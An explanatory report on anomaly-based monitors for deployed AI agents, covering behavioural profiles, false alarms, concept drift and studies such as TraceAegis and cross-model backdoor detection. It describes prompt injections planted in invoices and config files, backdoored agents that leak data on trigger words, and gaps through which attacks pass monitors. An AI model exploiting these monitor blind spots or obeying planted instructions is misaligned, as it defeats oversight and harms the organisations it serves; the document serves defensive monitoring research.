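# Concept drift and false alarms in anomaly-based monitors of deployed AI agents

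## What does an anomaly-based monitor learn from an agent's past runs?

An anomaly-based monitor is security software that learns how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when the system does something else. Engineers have monitored computer users, programs and networks this way since the 1980s, and they now do the same with AI agents, which can pay bills, send mail and edit files with little human supervision. Normal behaviour can change for innocent reasons, so the monitor has to keep updating to avoid flagging more and more harmless actions, but a patient attacker may then be able to shift what it treats as normal.

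More than 81% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI said their organisations rely on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. Only about half keep a baseline of normal behaviour for AI agents, and nearly half rated their organisation "not at all effective" at establishing one. A vendor's survey deserves some suspicion, but the obstacles respondents named most often, false positives and the difficulty of defining normal, follow fairly directly from how these monitors work.

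### Agents, tool calls and traces

In this report, an agent is a large language model that carries out a task by using outside software over several steps. Its developer writes a system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's role and limits. The model reads the user's request, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. Each action is a tool call, which sends a tool name and a set of arguments to one piece of outside software and gets back a response.

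The response goes back into the text the model reads, so it affects the next call. An attacker who can write to a web page, support ticket or document that the agent will read can plant instructions there, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Most of the research below concerns agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in 2024 as an open standard to replace the custom connection that each new data source had required, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The protocol's maintainers now count close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since their July 2026 revision, requests sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a server that sits between the agent and its tools)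 can read the name without opening the body of the message. That makes a gateway a convenient place for a monitor, which can log every call there, and block one if necessary, without access to the model.

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls in one run. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trace as τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step s consists of a tool name, the arguments and the response. A trace contains neither the system prompt nor the model's reasoning. Someone who monitors another team's agent may have access only to the trace.

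### From known attacks to normal behaviour

A monitor can search a trace for attacks that somebody has already described. A rule might block every email to an address outside the company, or every tool response that contains a familiar injection phrase. The older security literature calls this misuse detection, and it requires somebody to think of the attack first. Anomaly detection needs no description of the attack. It assumes that an intrusion, though its nature is unknown, will make the system behave differently from usual (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996, *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*). Many systems combine the two methods.

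Dorothy Denning set out the classic form of this approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each user normally uses a computer's resources, compares new audit records with the profile and reports departures. Forrest and colleagues describe monitors of this kind as slowly adaptive. They adjusted the profile to gradual changes in a user's habits and treated abrupt changes as possible intrusions.

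Forrest and colleagues monitored programs instead of users because they considered a program's behaviour narrower and steadier than a person's. They recorded system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They slid a short window along the record and listed, for each call, which calls followed it one place later, two places later and so on. The resulting table defined normal behaviour. To test a new record, they slid the same window along it and counted the combinations missing from the table. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

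For the mail program sendmail, researchers staged 112 messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, which reduced to a table of about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. The method depends on this compactness, because if a program's normal runs contained every possible combination of calls, nothing could count as abnormal.

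The attacks stood out, but only slightly. With a window of 11 calls, successful intrusions through sendmail produced mismatches in 0.3% to 5.3% of cases. A harmless forwarding loop, in which two misconfigured accounts bounce the same message back and forth, produced 2.3%, more than some of the attacks. Any cut-off low enough to catch every attack would therefore also have flagged the loop. The test gives little evidence about false alarms on ordinary mail, because Forrest and colleagues added every mismatch from their normal messages to the table, and they had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server. They also noted that a table applies to only one software version and configuration, and that they had made no provision for normal behaviour to change over time.

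### The four parts of a monitor

Monitors for AI agents have the same parts. The features are what the monitor extracts from a trace, such as tool names and their order, argument values or response length. The behavioural profile is the stored description of normal behaviour, which the monitor builds from the features of past traces. The anomaly score measures how far a new trace or action lies from the profile. The threshold is the score at which the monitor flags or blocks a trace or action; in the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, it flags trace τ when f(τ) ≥ θ. The profile and threshold together determine the permitted envelope, the set of behaviours that the monitor lets pass.

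Past traces can come from staged runs or from live use. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) used both sources for ordinary programs. Staged runs are easier to keep free of attacks, but they contain only the situations that somebody thought to stage. Live runs are more varied but may already include an attack.

A false positive, or false alarm, is a benign run that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign runs that it flags. Some monitors judge single actions, in which case the rate refers to actions. Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly harmful. Precision depends on something outside the monitor, namely the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful. Writing π for the base rate, TPR for recall and FPR for the false positive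 rate, Abbasi and colleagues give

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With the same error rates, then, a monitor has lower precision wherever attacks are rarer.

Concept drift is a change over time in the behaviour a monitor learned from, or in which behaviour counts as benign. In agents, it usually comes from new tools, revised prompts or replacement models. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for legitimate changes in an agent's tools or tasks.

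### An invoice agent

Suppose a company has an agent that handles supplier invoices, one per run, with four tools: read_invoice, look_up_supplier, schedule_payment and send_email. In an ordinary run, the agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's records, schedules the payment and emails a confirmation. Sometimes the invoice and the records disagree, so the agent skips the payment and emails the accounts department with a question.

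The company has logged 5,000 past runs, 4,600 of the ordinary kind and 400 that ended in a question. A very simple monitor takes as its features the ordered pairs of consecutive tools. The logs contain 14,600 such pairs, but only four different ones:

- read_invoice, then look_up_supplier
- look_up_supplier, then schedule_payment
- schedule_payment, then send_email
- look_up_supplier, then send_email

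The profile contains only those four pairs, out of the sixteen that four tools could form. A new run's anomaly score is the number of its pairs that are missing from the profile. The threshold is one, so the monitor flags any run with at least one unseen pair. The profile is frozen, meaning that nobody changes it after training.

Suppose that an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay without checking the supplier records. If the agent obeys, the trace goes from read_invoice straight to schedule_payment. That pair never occurred in the 5,000 past runs, so the monitor flags the run even if nobody anticipated this kind of attack.

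The same monitor misses an attack in which the agent performs the usual steps in the usual order but pays into the wrong bank account, because the profile doesn't include argument values. It also misses a run that starts with schedule_payment and then calls send_email, because the only pair of calls in that run also appears in past runs.

The monitor also flags normal behaviour that is missing from the past runs it learned from. Suppose that about once in 10,000 runs the agent misspells a supplier's name and looks it up twice. The chance that 5,000 past runs contain no example is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. If they contain none, the monitor will flag the retry whenever it happens, although the agent is working as it always has. For a habit that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance of having no example is below 1%. So even without drift, a profile learned from examples covers nearly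 all common behaviour but misses much of the rare behaviour.

Dang's system, Praetor, refines this scheme by distinguishing calls to the same tool by the names of up to three preceding tools. It blocks any call that has no precedent in its context, so a run that began with a payment would fail at the first step. It also learns a permitted range for numerical arguments, with 5% slack by default. For text arguments, it learns a region around past values in a numerical representation of meaning. By default, Praetor discards any context that occurred fewer than three times in the training traces, so a rare habit may still be treated as abnormal even if it appears in the logs. Dang designed Praetor for agents with a narrow task and a small, stable set of tools.

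### TraceAegis

The designer of any such refinement has to decide which differences between traces matter. If the profile is too literal, every harmless reordering of steps triggers an alarm. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the more fully worked-out answers. The monitor, developed at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, uses only the tools' inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can log.

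The running example is a clinic agent that fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call the two in either order. A monitor that compared whole sequences would treat the two orders as different behaviours.

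TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. Each tool starts at the level given by its earliest position in any past trace. An algorithm then goes through the traces and moves a tool up wherever its level is inconsistent with those of its neighbours. After each move, it rechecks every other trace that contains the tool, and it stops when no more tools need to move. In the clinic, the keyword tool ends up on level one, the triage tool on level two and the departments together on level three. As more traces come in, the model can add relations between tools but never removes any.

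Next, the monitor cuts each trace into execution units, short paths that take one tool from each level. For example, a trace that calls the keywords, triage, orthopedics and psychiatry tools in that order becomes two units, one ending in orthopedics and one in psychiatry. The clinic has 18 departments, so the monitor has only 18 units to learn, compared with 306 ordered ways to visit two departments.

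In the third step, a language model reads each unit with its arguments and responses and writes a rule stating which conditions lead to which action. The model then merges all the rules for the same sequence of tools into one general rule. For example, it might merge "knee pain leads to orthopedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopedics" into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics". Its instructions for merging are to keep conditions that appear in most instances and remove outliers. This presumably makes the rules tidier, though it could also remove a valid but uncommon symptom.

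TraceAegis then runs two checks on a new trace. The structural check splits the trace into units and flags the trace as anomalous if any unit is not among those TraceAegis has learned. If the trace passes, a language model runs the semantic check, comparing the conditions in the trace with those in the rule, in order. "Chest discomfort" may match "chest pain", and extra details are allowed, but every set of conditions needs at least one match. For example, if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace passes the structural check but fails the semantic one.

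Here the features are tool names, order, arguments and responses, and the profile consists of levels, units and rules. The score is just two yes-or-no answers. There is no numerical threshold that an operator could raise when false alarms become too frequent, and the strictness of the semantic check depends on the wording of a prompt and how a model interprets it.

When applied by hand to the invoice agent, the published algorithm no longer raises a false alarm on the double lookup, because both lookups are on the same level and the resulting units are familiar. The run that opens with a payment now fails, since no known unit starts with a payment. But the algorithm also puts schedule_payment and send_email on the same level, because in 400 past runs the email came directly after the lookup. A run that sends the confirmation before scheduling the payment therefore passes the structural check,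 although it never occurred in the logs and the crude pair monitor would have flagged it. The wider tolerance removes some false alarms but also lets through some odd behaviour that only the semantic check can still catch.

Accounts differ on how much manual work TraceAegis needs. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, objects that it requires labelled templates for each scenario, whereas Liu and colleagues present its extraction of units and rules as automatic. Both are partly right, because the extraction is automatic but someone has to supply traces known to be benign for each agent and adapt the prompts to the agent's field.

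### How well TraceAegis performed

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from two simulated agents, the clinic agent and one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent has 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain a sequence of calls that never occurs in normal operation. The other half follow a normal sequence but have the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

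The evaluation of TraceAegis used five different language models to write and check the rules, and compared the results with those of the same models judging traces unaided. The five models were part of the monitor, and the agent it observed stayed the same. Performance was measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which reaches 1 only if both do.

| Model inside the monitor | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
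|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved on the unaided model in all ten comparisons. Its best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent (the paper's introduction swaps them). Most of the gain seems to come from the hierarchical division of traces into units. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Removing the behavioural rules lowered it only to about 0.9. Given undivided traces, the language model wrote muddled rules, one of which mixed gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into a single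 pattern.

TraceAegis was more reliable at detecting unfamiliar sequences than familiar ones with wrong content. On the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences whichever model it used, but between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content. Checking whether a path has occurred before takes only a lookup, while the check on whether its content makes sense depends on the model.

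Liu and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, but it can be estimated from their precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test set of 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Assuming that split, TraceAegis flagged between 3% and 8% of benign runs with its two best models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, and about 36% with Gemma-3-27B on the clinic agent. The false alarm rate would therefore depend heavily on which model the monitor uses.

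In the second test, a technology company's red team (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) targeted an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities in five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings at runtime. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 crafted path anomalies, or 94.3%. It also picked out 14 plainly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. Liu and colleagues call the 94.3% figure accuracy, but it is recall because all 140 cases were attacks. They give no count of false alarms for this test. They describe only two kinds of injection, so the 140 cases are probably less varied than one might expect from their number.

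None of these tests involved an agent that had changed. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that the TraceAegis test set was about 50% attacks, with no shift between training and test data. The benign test runs came from the same agents, with the same tools and workflows, as the runs used to build the profile. The estimate of 3% to 8% is therefore the false alarm rate when nothing has changed. If the clinic opened a nineteenth department, the profile would have no unit for it, and the structural check would flag every patient the agent correctly sent there.

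## Why do new tools, revised prompts and new models make benign actions look abnormal?

Opening a nineteenth department would change what the clinic agent does without changing which actions are harmful. In other cases, an agent makes the same calls as before, but one of them has become harmful. Research on concept drift treats these as separate problems, and an anomaly-based monitor responds to them very differently.

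### Changes in behaviour and changes in what is benign

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, cover systems that predict a label y from a set of features X. For an agent monitor, X stands for the features of a trace, and y says whether the run is benign or harmful. Let p₀(X, y) be the probability of meeting a run with features X and label y at some earlier time, and p₁(X, y) the same probability later. Gama and colleagues say that drift has occurred if, for some X,

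p₀(X, y) ≠ p₁(X, y).

This joint probability is the product p(X, y) = p(X) × p(y | X), where p(X) is how common a kind of behaviour is and p(y | X) is how likely a run with those features is to be benign or harmful. Gama and colleagues call a change in p(X) virtual drift and a change in p(y | X) real drift. Earlier writers used "virtual" in other ways. Originally it meant that the training data were incomplete, while nothing in the world had changed. That sense would cover the invoice agent's rare double lookup.

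Suppose the company with the invoice agent starts buying from abroad, and the agent begins to convert currencies. This is virtual drift, because the runs are new but harmless. Real drift would occur if the company lowered the limit for payments without a manager's approval from 10,000 to 5,000 euros. An unapproved payment of 7,000 euros would then break the rules, even though its trace would look like that of a payment allowed before the change.

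Both can happen at once. If the vendor of the accounting software builds the supplier check into read_invoice, a benign run will go straight from read_invoice to schedule_payment, a sequence that previously indicated a hijacked agent.

Most of this literature treats real drift as the serious kind. A classifier trained on benign and harmful examples learns the boundary between them, and virtual drift does not move that boundary, according to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022). The survey still recommends detecting virtual drift because it can trigger false alarms and needless adaptation.

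An anomaly-based monitor learns only from benign runs and flags whatever was rare in them. Virtual drift therefore directly causes false alarms. Real drift on its own produces no new alarms, because the traces look the same as before. The monitor fails to flag behaviour that has become harmful and keeps flagging behaviour that has become acceptable.

Experiments on other kinds of data show the same effect. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) tested anomaly detectors for graphs (networks of linked items) on five real-world datasets. The detectors separated anomalies well from the kinds of normal item they had trained on. When new but benign categories appeared, as when an online shop adds products, the detectors gave them inflated anomaly scores and struggled to tell them from real anomalies.

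### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. Gama and colleagues distinguish four patterns, which would look roughly like this for the invoice agent:

| Pattern | What happens | Example | False alarms with a frozen profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | New behaviour replaces old at one moment | A new model takes over every run on Monday | Jump and stay high |
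| Gradual | Old and new behaviour alternate, and the new becomes more common | A new version handles 5% of runs, then 50%, then all | Climb with the new version's share |
| Incremental | Behaviour moves through many small steps | Payments grow a little every month | Stay low until amounts pass the learned range |
| Recurring | An earlier behaviour returns | The agent follows a special procedure at year end | Rise and fall each year |

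The boundaries between types of drift are loose. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers count incremental drift as a form of gradual drift. Harmful behaviour also drifts. In one of the paper's examples, payment fraudsters slowly move from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots.

A one-off deviation is an outlier, and the monitor need not adapt to it. But a single alarm may come from an outlier, an attack or the start of drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first few examples of new behaviour in a gradual drift are easy to mistake for random noise.

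### A fifth tool

Giving the invoice agent a fifth tool, convert_currency, raises the number of possible pairs from 16 to 25. All nine new pairs include convert_currency, and none of them occurs in the 5,000 past runs. The monitor therefore flags every run in which convert_currency comes before or after another call, which in practice is every run that uses it.

Suppose the monitor used to flag 0.5% of benign runs, and 12% of benign runs now use the converter. If the other 88% look the same as before, the new false positive rate is

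0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.005 = 0.1244,

or about 12.4%. At 1,000 benign runs a day, 5 false alarms become about 124. The number of unseen pairs matters much less than how often the agent uses the tool. If only 0.1% of runs used the converter, the rate would rise from 0.5% to just 0.6%.

More detailed profiles can be harder to repair. If a monitor distinguishes calls by the three tools used before them, as Dang's Praetor can, the new tool makes its own call and up to three later calls unfamiliar. If an operator adds only the converter to the list of permitted calls, the monitor may still block the payment that follows it.

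Tools change often enough for this to matter. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared 604 releases of 39 packages for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The releases dated from January 2025 to September 2026. Between successive sampled releases, developers added 907 tools in total and made 1,197 changes to the input schemas of existing tools, the formal lists of arguments those tools accept. Third-party servers accounted for 1,110 of the schema changes. Ameur and colleagues caution that the sample doesn't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

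*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Withdrawing a tool can also create pairs of consecutive calls that the monitor has not seen, because calls that the tool used to separate now follow each other directly.

Neither count can be converted directly into a number of false alarms, because a new tool that the agent never calls does not change its traces, while a single frequently called one can have the effect calculated above.

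Servers also fail. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An agent that gets an error may retry the call or turn to another tool, so an outage can fill benign traces with sequences that are new to the monitor.

### Tool servers that change their own descriptions

An agent's behaviour can change even if its operator changes nothing. An MCP server supplies a written description of each tool, and the model uses these descriptions to select its actions. The server's maintainer can therefore alter the agent's behaviour by editing a description.

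Liu, Hu and colleagues give an example in which an agent looks for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. At first it passed the city names to the ticket tool and got all the trains between the two cities. An update then changed one argument's description to include the fact that station codes were available from a second tool. The agent started to fetch station codes first, so it searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from perfect to 5 out of 10.

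A monitor trained on the old runs could flag the extra lookup as an intrusion. This would be a false positive, because nobody attacked the agent, though the operator might well want to know that the results had got worse.

Edits that change only a tool's description are common. In the *SchemaCaps* sample, requiring fresh approval whenever a tool's schema or description changed would have triggered 2,004 requests, compared with 1,197 if only schema changes counted. In the other 807 cases, only the description changed.

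Liu, Hu and colleagues measured the effect on agents by having a language model rewrite 123 servers over five rounds, imitating the kinds of change they had seen in real servers. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by roughly 35%, and agents made many redundant calls by trial and error. Average task scores fell from 7.23 to 6.24 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.15 to 6.77 for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions were among the most disruptive changes, while removing tools did little harm.

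The rewritten servers were simulations, but scores also differed by 4% to 12% between versions of real servers. Agents did worse on the older versions of those real servers, so updates don't always hurt performance. The study scored results and ran no monitor, so it supports the claim that tool changes alter traces but doesn't show how many alarms would follow.

A server update can also change what a call does while the call itself stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents several cases:

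- If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private.
- A database server called DBHub let one call modify the database in what was supposed to be read-only mode. A later version rejects the same call with an error.

The GitHub case is close to pure real drift, because the same request became safer or more dangerous from one version to another. In the DBHub case, a monitor that checks tool responses would encounter an unfamiliar error because the developers had fixed a vulnerability.

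### A revised prompt

A new system prompt can make the agent use the same tools in another order or a different number of times. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to email the accounts department before it pays anything over 5,000 euros. Runs with large invoices now contain send_email followed by schedule_payment, a pair missing from the profile. If these runs make up 8% of benign runs, the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to about 8.5%, by the same calculation as for a new tool.

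Other revisions would not trigger this monitor. If the new prompt drops the confirmation email, the run ends after schedule_payment and contains no unseen pair. A monitor that also used the number of calls as a feature might flag the run. Whether a revision causes false alarms therefore depends as much on which features the monitor uses as on the size of the change.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, provide a rare measurement of how much a prompt can change an agent's behaviour. They trained classifiers to recognise which of 14 language models was controlling a web browser from only its actions on the page and their timing. On one set of shopping tasks, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.917. When they changed the task prompt to prescribe a fixed browsing procedure, F1 fell to 0.443. Retraining on runs with the new prompt raised it to 0.955, and a classifier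 trained on runs with both prompts scored 0.889 on the old one and 0.910 on the new one.

The drop is in the classifier's ability to recognise models, so it isn't a false alarm rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues also chose the prompt to hide differences between models, so it is a more drastic revision than most. Still, changing the wording made a good classifier unreliable even though the models and websites stayed the same.

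Changing the harness has a similar effect. The harness is the software that shows the model its surroundings, carries out its actions and returns the results. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one browser harness and tested it on another, its performance fell to near chance. An update to the agent framework could therefore cause drift even if the model, prompt and tools stay the same.

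How often operators revise prompts is less clear. Hirschberg (2026) says in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* that models, prompts and toolchains change weekly or daily, but gives no data. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells monitoring software.

### A new model

When an operator replaces the model, almost everything in a trace can change at once, including the choice of tools, the number of steps, the length of arguments and the time between calls. The most direct experiment is in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025), which tested whether a detector trained on one model's traces works on another's.

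Sanna collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's Chat V3.1. The agents worked on 100 tasks, such as web research, data analysis and debugging. Half of the traces were benign. The other half came from agents with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. In one kind, malicious examples in the agent's context taught it to read data files and reveal their contents when a request contained words such as "confidential". In the other, Sanna replaced some tools with versions that sent copies of the data to a simulated outside address.

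From each trace, Sanna extracted 51 features:

- 15 on the sequence of actions
- 14 on the flow of data
- 12 on the use of tools
- 10 on timing

Sanna trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 160 traces from each of six models, then tested each classifier on traces from all six. Accuracy averaged 92.7% when the training and test traces came from the same model, ranging from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4. It averaged 49.2% across different models, about the same as random guessing. The highest cross-model accuracy was 54%, from a classifier trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1.

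It would be easy to read 49.2% as meaning that the detectors flagged half of all benign runs, but the figure doesn't say that. With equal numbers of benign and backdoored traces,

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2,

where TPR is recall and FPR the false positive rate. An accuracy of 0.492 therefore means that FPR = TPR + 0.016. The detectors flagged benign traces slightly more often than backdoored ones, but the average false positive rate could lie anywhere between 1.6% and 100%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 50%, and so would one that flagged everything.

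To explain the failure, Sanna measured how much each feature varied between models, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Sixteen features were stable, with a coefficient below 0.2, and eight of them described the sequence of actions. Eight features were unstable, with a coefficient of 0.8 or more. Five of these described timing, and none described the sequence of actions. Sanna concludes that the detectors relied on timing patterns specific to one model.

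That is plausible, but Sanna reports no test in which the detectors ran without the timing features. The two least stable features were in fact the number of mentions of sensitive data and the variation in output size. Stability alone also doesn't make a feature useful. Three of the most stable data-flow and sequence features, including the number of dependencies between steps, have a coefficient of exactly 0.000. They may never have varied, in which case they couldn't help detect anything.

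The feature that best separated benign from backdoored traces was different for every model. It was the complexity of the data flow for GPT-5.1, the average duration of a step for Grok, and the variety of consecutive action pairs for DeepSeek. This may explain more than the previous finding, because a rule learned from one model would rely on the wrong feature in another.

### Telling the detector which model is running

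Sanna tried three remedies. A vote among the six detectors scored only 62.8%, because for any given trace, five of the six had been trained on a different model from the one that produced it. A single detector trained on traces from all six models scored 89.8%. Adding the model's identity as a fifty-second feature raised this to 90.6%, close to the specialised detectors' 92.7%.

Most of the recovery came from training on all the models. Adding the model's identity, which Sanna presents as the remedy, contributed only 0.8 percentage points. Every model in the test was also in the training data, so the 90.6% does not measure how well the detector handles a model it has never seen. Sanna acknowledges that a new model has no protection until someone collects enough traces from it, and suggests about 200, half of them backdoored. The method also requires the operator to know which model is running.

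For an anomaly-based monitor, the experiment has further limits:

- The detectors were supervised classifiers that learned from backdoored examples as well as benign ones. A monitor trained only on benign traces could do better or worse when the model changes.
- The backdoors were synthetic, and Sanna checked that each backdoored trace deviated noticeably from benign ones on at least two features. Real attacks may be subtler.
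- The models ran on different providers' hardware, so the timing features may partly reflect network delays and server load.
- The six were different models, mostly from different companies. Operators more often move to the next version of the same model, which might behave more like its predecessor.

Later work helps with the last two points. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind a coding agent from how the agent worked, without using response times. They gave each agent small programming tasks with a built-in problem. In one, the first test run failed with a temporary error, and they recorded whether the agent retried at once or looked for the cause. In another, a test contradicted the user's instructions.

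The 24 models tested included close relatives such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The method identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness, compared with about 4% for guessing. Successive versions thus seem to leave different traces even without timing data. However, each identification used six runs of tasks designed to bring out differences, and it used the agent's text as well as its actions. A monitor that sees one ordinary run has much less evidence, and a difference that identifies a model may still be too small to cross an alarm threshold.

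The browser study by Lugoloobi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Timing was the strongest clue to a model's identity, and random delays between actions badly weakened the classifier. After retraining on delayed traces, the classifier recovered most of its performance by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked. Dropping timing features would probably make a monitor less sensitive to a change of model, but the change could still affect it.

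The operator may not know that the model has changed. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, lists silent updates by the provider as a distinct cause of failure in deployed AI systems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly checks the probabilities a model gives to the first token of its answer. The method found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of online model services. It can detect a single step of extra training, so some of these shifts may have been too small to affect an agent's tool calls.

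### A different mix of tasks

False alarms can multiply even if the agent works exactly as before. The overall false positive rate is an average over the kinds of task the agent receives, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the invoice monitor flags 0.1% of benign runs on domestic invoices and 10% on foreign ones, because the past runs contained few foreign invoices. With 4% foreign invoices, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If the company expands abroad and the share rises to 40%, the rate becomes

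0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.0406,

or about 4.1%. The agent, the tools and the profile are all the same as before. Seasonal work has this effect repeatedly, so a monitor trained between February and November may perform badly every December.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifiers trained on one kind of task transferred poorly to another, even on the same website. Training on several kinds together restored good performance.

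### Two versions at once

Operators often release a new version to a small share of traffic first, so that they can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Suppose the version of the invoice agent with the currency converter, on which the monitor flags 12.4% of benign runs, handles 5% of the traffic. The overall false positive rate is then

0.05 × 0.124 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%. At 1,000 runs a day, that means 11 false alarms instead of 5, which is easy to dismiss as a bad day. At half of the traffic the rate is about 6.5%. If the operator then withdraws the new version, the alarms stop, only to return with the next attempt. Grouping alarms by version would show the problem at once, but the monitor can do that only if each trace records which version produced it.

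Even a single run can mix versions. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes this problem in business processes, where a new procedure may apply to cases already under way. Ameur and colleagues note that an MCP server can also announce a changed list of tools mid-session. The trace then begins under one set of tools and ends under another, and may match neither version's normal behaviour.

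Several versions of a tool may also run at once. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, ordinary routing or a rollback can send a call to a different version of the server from the one the agent prepared it for. An agent that relies on version 1.4 of GitHub's server to make a repository private may reach version 1.3 and create a public one, and the request in the trace will look normal.

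## How many false alarms do these monitors raise, and how far can the figures be trusted?

How many alarms are worth reading depends on the monitor's false positive rate, how many of the agent's runs are harmful, and whether the monitor judges whole runs or single actions. Published false positive rates range from a few percent to two thirds of benign runs, and the highest come from detectors that don't learn a profile of normal behaviour.

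### From a balanced test to a working day

Sanna's best general detector, the one that knew which model was running, caught 93% of backdoored runs with a precision of 92.9%. Half of the test runs were backdoored. To show what this would mean in practice, Sanna imagines a company that handles 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1%, or 100, are harmful. The detector catches 93 of them and misses 7. It also flags 7.1% of the 9,900 benign sessions, which makes about 703 false alarms. The precision is then

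93 / (93 + 703) ≈ 0.117,

or about 12%. Only one alarm in nine is real, although the detector is exactly as good as it was in the test.

The formula for precision given earlier is easier to apply when rewritten, in the same notation, in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

For this detector, TPR / FPR is 0.93 / 0.071, or about 13. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by 13. In the balanced test the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 13 to 1, which is a precision of 92.9%. At a base rate of 1% they start at 1 to 99 and end at only 13 to 99. If the detector's error rates stay the same, the results for other base rates are:

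| Share of runs that are harmful | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.9% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 12% | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 76 |
| 0.01% | 0.13% | 763 |

The 1% is an assumption for this example. The real share could be much lower for an agent that few outsiders can reach.

Even the estimate of 703 false alarms a day is uncertain, because Sanna's figures don't quite agree. With equal numbers of benign and backdoored runs, a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 7.1% give an accuracy of about 93%, but Sanna reports 90.6% for this detector. If the reported accuracy and recall are both right, the false positive rate must be 11.8%, which would mean about 1,170 false alarms a day and a precision of 7%.

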